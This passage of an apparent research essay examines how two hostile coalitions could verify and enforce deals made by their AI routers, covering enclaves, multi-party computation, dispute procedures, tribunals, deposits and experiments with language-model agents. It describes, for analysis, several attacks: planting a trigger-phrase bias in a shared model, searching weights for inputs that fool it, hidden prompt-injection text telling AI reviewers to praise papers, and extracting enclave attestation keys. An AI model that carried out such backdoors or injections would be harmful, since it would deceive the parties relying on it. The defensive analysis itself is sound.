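For this to work, the model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Otherwise, something A entered in March could influence an answer to B in April. The system around the model must also restrict information to fixed channels in and out, and let both sides verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in place. Finally, both sides must believe that the model is capable of the task and has no hidden loyalties.

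Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is only partly achievable. They note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so operators have to resort to measures such as cutting the power between sessions. They imagine a special chip in a cage that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. But as Harack, Trager and colleagues explained, nobody can yet image a whole advanced chip without destroying it.

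A model that both sides can examine also creates a risk. If B has a copy of the weights, it can search for a month for a description of its exercise that makes the model output "no disruption", then use that description in the real session.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a precise task, checking whether colourings of 1,000 random networks gave connected points different colours. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings. Current models are far stronger, but it is still useful to know that models in the test succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it themselves. Where a question is precise enough, A and B could have the model write a program, read it themselves, and accept the program's result.

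### Computing without a trusted machine

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides carry out an agreed calculation by exchanging encrypted messages, without either seeing the other's input. It doesn't require a trusted chip or model. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

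Suppose the strait has five lanes, and each side writes 1 for a lane it will use and 0 for one it won't. A has 11000 and B has 01010, so they conflict in lane two. The calculation consists of small steps. For each lane, one step gives 1 if both digits are 1, and further steps combine the results into a single digit that is 1 if there is any conflict. One standard method then works as follows:

1. A replaces every 0 and 1 that could occur in the calculation with a random code. It encrypts the table for each step so that a pair of input codes unlocks only the correct output code.
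2. A sends B the encrypted tables and the codes for A's own digits. B can't tell which codes stand for 0 and which for 1.
3. B gets the codes for its own digits through a procedure called oblivious transfer. A doesn't learn which codes B took, and B can't read the ones it didn't take.
4. B works through the tables and arrives at a final code. A supplies the key that shows whether this code means 0 or 1.

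A could cheat by preparing tables for a different calculation. Stronger versions of the method prevent this but cost more.

Five lanes take a fraction of a second, but running a language model takes billions of such steps. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Enclaves slow a model by less than 7 per cent in benchmarks cited in the same paper.

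A and B should therefore use multi-party computation to compare routes and reserve enclaves for questions that need a model. They would still have to limit the number of questions, because an answer of "conflict" reveals just as much when it comes from an encrypted calculation.

### Accuracy, leaks and delays

Duddu and He built a working version of the trusted third party that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. They ran three small open-weights models in an enclave that covered an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. An enclave doesn't stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer, so they trained each model to resist questions designed to extract secrets. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then checked every answer and rewrote any that seemed to reveal a secret. The main model also produced outputs of a fixed length, so its running time revealed nothing about the answer. The enclave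 signed hashes of the weights, the inputs and the output.

In one test, the models had to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain names, places and dates. The table compares the original models with the protected ones. Accuracy measures the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and leaks are the share of answers that revealed a secret in response to hostile questions.

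| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, protected | Leaks, original | Leaks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 59% | 2% |

The protection reduced accuracy more when the models had to find what several private lists had in common. Gemma's score on this task fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

An unprotected answer took two to three seconds, a checked one 10.5 to 12, and a rewritten one about 40. Attestation added about 0.1 per cent. Searching a private database of 80 records took about 27 times as long as an ordinary search, because the model had to read every record to hide which ones it needed.

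A leak rate of 3 per cent is too high when an opponent can keep asking questions. If each answer leaks independently, 100 hostile questions would extract at least one secret 95 per cent of the time. The true rate is probably higher. A program marked the secrets in advance, and leaks of anything it missed weren't counted, so Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound. They also used Qwen3-8B both to catch leaks and to judge whether any had got through, so it could easily have missed the same leak twice.

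### Trials between real organisations

AI developers and the organisations that test their models have a similar problem. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the tester wants to hide its questions so that the developer can't train a model to pass. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

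The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the program. Half an hour for each approval would be too slow for two routers that query each other all day, so A and B would have to approve a program once and reuse it.

A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside evaluators were testing a Gemini model on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. However, the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper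 with the servers. Organisations that work together may accept that, but B would hardly accept it from A.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the 2024 pilot's approach could already work at scale, and that enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models. He does not think they are safe for state secrets, because their designers did not build them to withstand attacks by a great power.

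### Who holds the key and who holds the machine

Anyone who obtains the secret key used for attestation can sign a false report that the agreed program is running. A government might get such a key from a manufacturer on its territory, which gives A and B another reason to distrust each other's chips.

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could obtain these keys without the manufacturer's help. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that enclaves are supposed to keep data secret and computations correct even when an attacker has full control of the machine. The attack used equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). It extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines, so both secrecy and attestation failed. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use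 these keys to run AI workloads without the protection that Nvidia's chips are supposed to provide. Two other physical attacks on enclaves had come out in the preceding weeks, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

This may be a remote danger for a company that rents enclaves from a reputable cloud provider, but A and B are opponents. If B hosts the enclave, B's engineers have all the access they need, and A can't rely on an attestation to tell whether they have used it. The machine would have to be in a building that both sides guard, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed.

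A and B could also run every session on two enclaves, one from a manufacturer that A trusts and one from a manufacturer that B trusts, and accept an answer only if both enclaves give it. Suppose each enclave has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under an opponent's control. A false answer would be accepted only if both enclaves were under such control, which has a probability of 1 per cent. But each enclave holds all the ship positions, so the chance that someone can read them rises from 10 per cent with one enclave to 19 per cent with two.

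### Bias in the shared model

Attestation can show which model ran, but not whether the model is fair. Jin and colleagues found a similar limit when they used enclaves to prove that an AI agent's responses had passed through a safety filter. The proof worked, but one of the filters they used recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a malicious developer could look for ways around the filter.

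Suppose B trained the shared model to favour B whenever a plan contains a certain harmless phrase. A can test for bias by submitting a case, swapping the names of the two coalitions and submitting it again. This would expose a model that always prefers B, but it would probably miss the bias B trained in, because A doesn't know which phrase to include in the case.

Each side could instead bring its own model, and the enclave could release an answer only when both models give the same one. B's model could then block an answer but couldn't impose a false one. Like the computers in Cankaya's isolated room, B's model could still leak secrets by disagreeing on purpose. Even if neither model does this, two models that each favour their owner will often disagree on the hardest questions, and A and B will need another way to settle those.

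## Deciding disputes when the evidence is ambiguous

On the night the clocks go back, one of B's tankers enters the strait at half past two. The slot from two to three belongs to B, but that hour occurs twice, and A believes the second one is its own. A challenges the order that sent the tanker, and the check run in the isolated room in B's data centre returns "fail" without giving a reason. The checking program may apply the rule as A reads it. A stray particle may have flipped a bit in a memory chip, so that the second run of the router produced a different timetable. Or B may have used a router that the two sides never agreed on.

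In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate breach. A side that can pass off every failed check as a malfunction has less reason to fear getting caught, but if its rival treats every bug as a deliberate breach, false alarms will soon end the agreement.

### Why most alarms are false

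Suppose the two sides check a million of B's orders in a year, and B cheats in 100 of them. The checks catch 90. Among the honest orders, faults cause 800 failures and misread rules cause another 200. A therefore sees 1,090 failures, of which 90 are cheating. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

P(cheating | failure) = P(failure | cheating) × P(cheating) / P(failure) = 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.00109 ≈ 0.083.

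The check wrongly fails just one honest order in a thousand, but honest orders are so much more common than dishonest ones that only about one alarm in twelve reflects actual cheating.

A and B can agree on all the error rates and still disagree about what a failure means. If A's intelligence service has heard that B urgently needs to move a convoy, it may estimate that B cheats on one order in 100. The same failure then implies a 90 per cent probability of cheating. B's engineers, who start from one in 10,000, will call that paranoid. A and B can resolve the dispute by collecting enough further evidence that their starting estimates hardly matter. Evidence that is 100,000 times as likely under cheating as under honesty raises the engineers' estimate to 91 per cent and the intelligence service's to 99.9 per cent.

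Some evidence comes from comparing cases. Random faults favour neither side, so the probability that eight unexplained failures would all put B's ships ahead by chance is 1 in 256. B could spoil this test by faking a few failures that delay its own ships, but it would lose time with each one.

### Investigating in stages

Cankaya recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces, and agreeing on a procedure in which B discloses more at each step. Cankaya does not specify the steps. One version for the strait could have five stages, ending in a binding decision. The table traces the same million checks through the first four.

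| Stage | What B reveals | Time | Failures left | Share that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Pass or fail | Seconds | 1,090 | 8% |
| Automatic re-check | Whether the failure recurs on other machines | Minutes | 330 | 27% |
| Fuller disclosure | Error logs, clock settings and software versions for that hour | One to three days | 125 | 68% |
| Joint technical panel | The order and the machine, to a few named engineers | Two to six weeks | 90 | 89% |

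The re-check clears 760 of the 800 faults, because a stray particle rarely strikes the same place twice. It clears none of the misread rules, because the same program makes the same mistake every time. A's engineers find those at the next stage, when they see the clock settings. The later stages also clear ten real cheats who have a good explanation ready. The remaining 90 cases go to arbitrators, who read the panel's report, hear both sides and give a binding decision, perhaps within three months.

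B opens its machines only for the cases that logs couldn't settle. Even so, 125 month-long investigations would keep about ten panels busy all year. A and B would have to combine cases with a common cause, such as all the failures on the night of the clock change.

A procedure can't always attribute a failure to error or malice, as Cankaya wants it to, because a disk can burn out and destroy the evidence. The treaty therefore needs a rule for unexplained failures. For example, if honest equipment leaves an average of four a year, the treaty could tolerate ten a year and treat each further one as a breach. An honest B would exceed the limit about once in 350 years, while a dishonest B would get at most ten unpunished breaches a year. One may be all B needs if it moves a convoy on the decisive day of a crisis, so for such orders, missing evidence should count against the side that was supposed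 to keep it.

### A safe default

If B's router makes 200 decisions a day, it will make 8,400 during a six-week investigation. A and B therefore have to decide beforehand what their systems do while a case is open. They could agree that both routers will switch automatically to a safe default, a fixed timetable with wide gaps between ships. This timetable might be worth 1.5 a day to each side, less than the 2 from normal operation but more than the 1 from a clogged strait.

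The trigger for the default needs to be chosen carefully because, with three failed checks a day, a default that lasted a day each time would never end. If the routers waited for the re-check, they would still switch to the default 330 times a year. If the default also applied only to the harbour that issued the disputed order, and the strait had 20 harbours, each would spend about 16 days a year on it.

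A could also try to trigger the default on purpose to delay one of B's convoys. Putting both sides on the fixed timetable makes this less attractive, except on days when A has nothing to ship.

The safe default depends on the task. A tanker can wait a day, but a hospital can't go without electricity. If A sells B power and they dispute a bill, A should by default keep supplying it at the last agreed price, and they can settle the difference later. The International Court of Justice can also order states to preserve the situation while it hears a case, but such orders usually take weeks, so the routers need default orders set in advance.

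### Commissions that could only talk

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences and created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent forum for discussing ambiguous evidence. Delegations from the two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their talks confidential.

At first this worked rather well. The Soviet delegation complained that the shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction hid the silos from satellites. The United States denied any breach but later cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The American delegation complained that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to have tracked missiles during flight tests, which the treaty banned. The Soviet side said the radar was there for safety and measurement, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Privacy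 helped in both cases because each government could change its behaviour without admitting to anything.

The commission failed when one side had too much to lose by giving way. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, since a radar far inland could help guide interceptors. Moscow said this one would track satellites. The two delegations argued for years, and the commission had no way to reach a finding while they disagreed. The dispute ended without a ruling in 1989, when the Soviet government changed its policy and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

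The INF Treaty had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission, and its last dispute went worse. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty allowed test flights at otherwise banned ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia flew the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

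For years the United States withheld details to protect its sources, and Russia replied that it couldn't answer such a vague charge. Washington publicly named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but put its range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers near Moscow. The United States did not attend, because looking at a missile's container doesn't show how far the missile can fly. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

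NATO's members endorsed the American finding. But the commission, which met about the dispute in 2016 and 2017, could act only if both governments agreed, and no one else had the authority to examine the secret evidence and rule on it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

### A tribunal that could decide

Iran and the United States were at least as hostile when they created a court that worked. In January 1981, after Iranian militants had held 52 Americans hostage for 444 days, the two governments reached a settlement through Algeria. The settlement created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague to decide claims by each country's citizens and companies against the other government, and certain claims between the governments.

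The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members. Iran appoints three, the United States appoints three, and those six choose the remaining three from other countries. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses them, so neither government can stall the tribunal by rejecting every candidate. Most cases go to a chamber of three, with one member from each group. When the Iranian and American members disagree, the neutral member's vote decides.

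The tribunal's awards are final, and Americans who won were paid from a security account at a Dutch bank, so they didn't have to wait for Iran to pay. The settlement put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into the account, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The tribunal has since closed more than 3,900 cases and awarded over $2.5 billion to American claimants.

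The tribunal also continued after two of its Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård, in September 1984, accusing him of bias. Hearings stopped for months and resumed after Iran replaced the two men. Iran later let the security account fall below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its obligation.

Neutral votes allowed this tribunal to decide cases when the Standing Consultative Commission could not, and the account gave its decisions effect. Its disputes were also easier to decide. A company that sues for an unpaid bill can show its contract without revealing details of a missile, and a judge can award half the sum, whereas a radar is either legal or illegal. The settlement also barred claims over the seizure of the hostages, which kept the most contentious question away from the tribunal.

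Iran had no equivalent account for its claims against the United States, and it accepted this because the settlement released billions of dollars of its other assets. A and B, bargaining as equals, would probably both have to pay in. They could use a panel much like this one for disputes over late tankers and unpaid fuel. A charge that B had hidden warships would be closer to the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and both governments might refuse to let three foreigners decide it.

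### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In the most recent precedent, in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation based on four sources, aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment.

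CNN published its story on 18 September. Two days later, American and Chinese officials met in New York for trade talks that included what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). After a summit in Washington the following week, both governments announced further talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which use nearly identical words. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Neither government linked the channel to the cargo ship. Huxiu infers the connection from the dates, which suggest it but don't prove it.

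The announcement left most of the rules undecided. In October it was still unsettled which incidents a side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it stays silent, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments also disagreed about who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, according to Huxiu. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, again described a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

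AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both presidents, who had met again in Shenzhen, wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the cargo ship case, a human was involved and stopped the operation just in time. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

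A channel like this can carry warnings and questions within minutes, faster than any tribunal could act, but nobody at either end has the authority to establish the facts or bind the other side. If Washington had called Beijing about the cargo ship, Beijing would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. By Bayes' rule, a denial that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probability that the charge is true. An offer to let inspectors open the containers at the next port would have lowered that probability, because a guilty government would be less willing to make it. A and B should therefore agree on what evidence goes with a message, such as the error logs and clock settings that their own procedure calls for.

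Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, calls the channel a good first step but notes that incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants China and the United States to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Letting a model decide

Human arbitrators are too slow for most of the disputes two routers could produce, and commercial arbitration has begun to automate. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

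The association used more than 1,500 earlier construction decisions to develop the system, and ordinary courts can enforce the results. A and B would start with no earlier decisions about the strait and no court to enforce new ones. They could build a collection of decisions by having human arbitrators decide the first few hundred real cases, or invented cases.

It is easy to test whether a model gives the same answer twice. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave three leading models 500 hard legal questions from real cases, repeating each question word for word. Depending on the model, the winner changed between attempts on about a tenth to a half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Newer models do better on rules with a clear answer. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran reported in 2026 that GPT-5 followed the law every time in an experiment about which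 state's law governs a car accident. Federal judges had done so only about half the time, partly because a judge may bend a rule to reach a result that seems fair. A and B would want strict rule-following for time slots, but perhaps not for a clause about unreasonable delay.

Bias is harder to predict. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models, one of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political subjects. The models largely agreed with one another when they weren't told who had written a statement. When the prompt attributed it to a Chinese author, all four agreed with it less, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek's model. A model may therefore be biased against its maker's own country. That would not reassure A about a model from B, because B could train a different bias into its next model.

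Hiding the parties' names may not prevent this bias, because with only two parties and a well-known coastline, a model could probably tell from the ships which party was which. A and B could instead apply the name-swapping test to every case, exchanging flags and harbours too, and send a case to humans if the winner changes. The test would still miss a bias that depends on a secret phrase.

Parties can also manipulate a model through the documents it reads. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that year that models grading answers often accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as a correct solution. B could put a similar line in a captain's log. The arbitrator would be safer if, where possible, it received only numbers and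 fixed codes, and a human read any free text first.

No test can prove that a model trained by one coalition is neutral, so each side can bring its own, as in the enclave, with a ruling taking effect only if both models agree. If each model is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they will agree on about 74 of the 90 cases that the technical panel couldn't resolve, and be wrong in about one of those. The other 16 go to human arbitrators, which is a manageable number.

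The estimate is too optimistic if both models learned from the same texts. Suppose they make the same mistake in 5 per cent of all cases, while each is still right 90 per cent of the time. They now agree in 81 cases, but are wrong in four or five of those. The humans get only nine cases, so the arrangement appears to run more smoothly while it produces more wrong rulings. If each model were loyal to its own side instead, the two would disagree more often and leave most cases to the humans. But if B's model ruled against B, A could give that ruling a lot of weight.

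A weakness of human appeal is that an arbitrator who sees a well-written draft may just sign it, especially when tired and with many more to read. A and B could measure this by giving the arbitrators a random tenth of the cases without the models' answers and comparing the results. They could also combine speed with review by letting the models' ruling apply immediately and giving the loser a month to appeal. A successful appeal would then have to bring compensation, because a slot can't be returned once its time has passed.

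### Showing that a system could bind its owner

Some disputes are about whether there was a deal at all. Suppose A's router offers B its dawn slot for 300 tonnes of fuel. B's router accepts and B's ships sail at dawn, but B then delivers only 200 tonnes. B says its router never had authority to promise more.

In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) use the example of an airline whose agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. They built a system called Talea, which stores the agents' messages as signed records using the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, and uses A2A to carry out tasks. A valid signature shows which account's key signed a message, but not whether the account holder is authorised to commit an organisation. A completed approval also doesn't show which version of an offer it covered. If a hotel raises its price after the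 airline's compliance check, the log can contain both a check and an acceptance even if nobody checked the final terms.

Adapted to the strait, their analysis suggests that A and B log at least the following:

1. The exact offer, with its hash, and an acceptance that cites this hash.
2. The owner's signed mandate for its router, including limits and an expiry date, as it stood at that moment.
3. Evidence that the signing key was valid then, because owners replace keys and some identity systems keep no history of the change.
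4. Every check and approval, linked to the version of the offer it covered.
5. Proof that the fuel and the slot were reserved for this deal.
6. The final confirmation, with an identifier that stops a repeated message from creating a second deal.

These records settle the fuel dispute in minutes. If the mandate allowed up to 500 tonnes, B owes another 100. If the limit was 200 tonnes and A had a copy of the mandate, A's router should have rejected the deal.

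Each side has to keep its own copy, because account holders on that protocol can delete their records. A shared log also can't show every record to every party. In the airline's case, each hotel is allowed to see only its own negotiation, so only the airline can combine all three. Eberhardt and Habiba tested the rules in a small formal model and reproduced failures when they removed selected controls. They did not measure whether shared records work better than direct exchanges with the same safeguards. That missing comparison hardly matters for two coalitions, since all their exchanges are direct.

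Hostile owners may also break the rules they have agreed to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers: agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A and B would belong in the middle tier, but the paper leaves out cases in which the people in charge break the agreed rules, which is what A and B fear most from each other.

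B could, for instance, cancel its router's mandate at noon and claim to have done so at dawn. To prevent this, the treaty can provide that a cancellation takes effect only when A receives it. Until then, B is bound by whatever its router signs within the limits. This rule creates a new danger, because A's hackers could steal the router's key and sign away B's slots. B can limit the damage by setting a low ceiling on what the router can sign alone and requiring a second signature on anything larger from an officer whose key is kept offline.

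## Intermediaries, deposits and penalties

If arbitrators rule that B owes A another 100 tonnes of fuel, B can ignore the ruling, because nobody can send officers to its depots. B will obey only if it would otherwise lose something that A or a third party already controls, such as A's future cooperation or money that B deposited with someone else before the dispute began. B could also hand its router's decisions to a mediator, which would leave it fewer chances to cheat.

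### Losing future cooperation

A can threaten to stop cooperating without any third party's help. Punishing a breach for ever deters cheating in the strait as long as the chance δ of another day is at least one half, but a single false alarm then ends cooperation permanently. A and B could instead answer a breach by breaking the rule for k days and then starting afresh, which deters B if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

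One day of punishment is never enough. Two days are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.55. If there is a false alarm on one day in 20, three-day punishments take up about 13 per cent of the time, which is a nuisance but far better than a permanent breakdown.

A's threat to punish B is weakest when B has the most to gain from breaking the rule. If breaking the rule today is worth g more than keeping it, even permanent punishment deters B only if δ is at least g/(1 + g). For a convoy worth 9, δ must be at least 0.9. A government that expects war next week puts a low value on next month's shipping, and it also has the most to gain from moving a convoy today.

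### Letting a mediator decide

A mediator chooses actions for those who delegate to it, following a plan it published in advance. In the strait, the mediator could plan to keep the rule for both sides if both delegate, and to break it for a side that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
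| A keeps the rule | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A breaks the rule | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by delegating as by acting alone, and if B delegates too, A gets 2 instead of 1. Both sides breaking the rule is still an equilibrium, but A risks nothing by delegating first. The result resembles program equilibrium, except that A and B need to read only the mediator's plan, not each other's code.

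Punishing an outsider does A no harm in this plan, because breaking the rule is already A's best reply to one. In other games, punishment can also hurt those who carry it out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses the example of people booking restaurants, where a mediator punishes the one person who didn't delegate by sending everyone who did to the same restaurant. The crowding spoils the evening for all of them. The paper proposes a mediator that never makes those who delegate worse off. A and B would face this choice if a third coalition started using the strait, since clogging it to punish the newcomer would delay their own ships.

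The mediator also needs real control over the ships. If B delegates and then radios its captains to sail in A's slot, B gets 3 and A gets 0, just as if there were no mediator.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose each side leaves a deposit D with a third party and loses it if the arbitrators find a breach. Let q be the chance that a cheat loses its deposit and f the chance that an honest side does. Breaking the rule still brings 1 more than keeping it, but it raises the expected loss from fD to qD. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

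D ≥ 1/(q − f).

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, D must be at least 1.33. Above that amount, keeping the rule is better whatever the other side does. An honest side loses about 0.07 a day to wrongful penalties, so it averages 1.93 instead of 2.

A larger deposit can't always make up for poor evidence. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.2, D has to be 10, and an honest side then loses 2 a day on average, which is worse than being in the clogged strait. If neither side receives the forfeited money, the scheme is worth joining only when q is at least twice f, so the false alarms that investigators fail to clear up matter as much as the cheats they miss.

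The deposit must also be large enough for the day when a breach is worth the most. Deterring a convoy worth 9 requires a deposit of 12, and if a side lost the whole deposit for every false alarm, an honest side would lose 0.6 a day. A and B could avoid this by holding 12 in reserve and setting each penalty according to the value of the breach.

The coalitions also have to decide who gets forfeited deposits. If each coalition receives the other's, wrongful penalties roughly cancel out over time, but each profits from every false accusation that succeeds. If the money goes to a sea-rescue fund, neither side gains by accusing the other falsely.

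A contract can replace the deposit with a payment between the two sides. If a side that breaks the rule has to pay 2 to the other side, keeping the rule earns 2 and breaking it earns 1, whatever the other side does. Both sides have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showing that payments each player promises on its own can't bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

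### What language models do with these devices

Besides repetition and contracts, Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation and mediation on the same six models and four games. Two of the six were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions. In the reputation games, each model met new partners and saw how they had behaved before. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the players voted and then played under the winning plan.

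The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from simulated populations in which the more successful models spread.

| Mechanism | Average of four games | Prisoner's Dilemma only | Four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.41 | Not measured |
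| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the strait, mediation and contracts did about equally well. Contracts did better overall, mainly because the two weakest models often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so would have improved their results. Reputation did worst, and even worse when the models could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. This matters little for A and B, since they always meet each other and can rely on repeated play.

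All of these figures depend on the experimenters' software, which enforced delegation as strictly as it enforced contracts. No model could take back its delegation or run out of money. The experiment therefore shows that current models recognise and accept good terms, but it can't show that two governments could enforce them. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that comparisons like this mostly leave out the cost of the mechanisms.

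Enforced contracts can also be unfair. In one game, where players pay into a common pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. The result varied widely between runs, but it suggests a risk for any coalition that lets its router sign contracts at its own discretion.

The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board on which every square required a red or a blue chip. Each player had chips of only one colour, so the two could promise to supply chips for each other's moves. Without a contract, the models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, with a range from 1 to 94 per cent. When software turned the agreement into code and supplied the chips automatically, the players'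 joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

Plain-language contracts, which a separate model interpreted at each move, did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished 46 per cent of the time with a plain-language contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a coded contract. The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the models made fewer of the extra trades they needed, often because they treated the contract as enough. A and B should therefore prefer a coded contract for time slots.

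### When contracts get in the way

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a different result for contracts. Ng and Shen put 18 agents based on the model DeepSeek-V3 in a simulated market for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one good, needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated, bringing the total to 34 traders.

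| Mechanism | Total gain of an average honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| A court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish other agents | 685 |

When both partners delegated a trade to the mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for every trade, and many refused because they saw the penalty clause as a risk. The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents still broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

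In Tewolde and colleagues' games, by contrast, the players agreed on a contract once and software applied it. This probably explains much of the difference, and it suggests that A and B should sign one standing contract for the strait instead of a new one for each ship.

The rankings are uncertain, however, because Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once. They also tried six sets of instructions for cheats that used a language model. The most effective set reduced honest agents' gains under mediation by 13 per cent, but the first set increased them by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen attribute the increase to the extra trade the cheats brought, but runs could differ by that much by chance.

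### How a clearinghouse works

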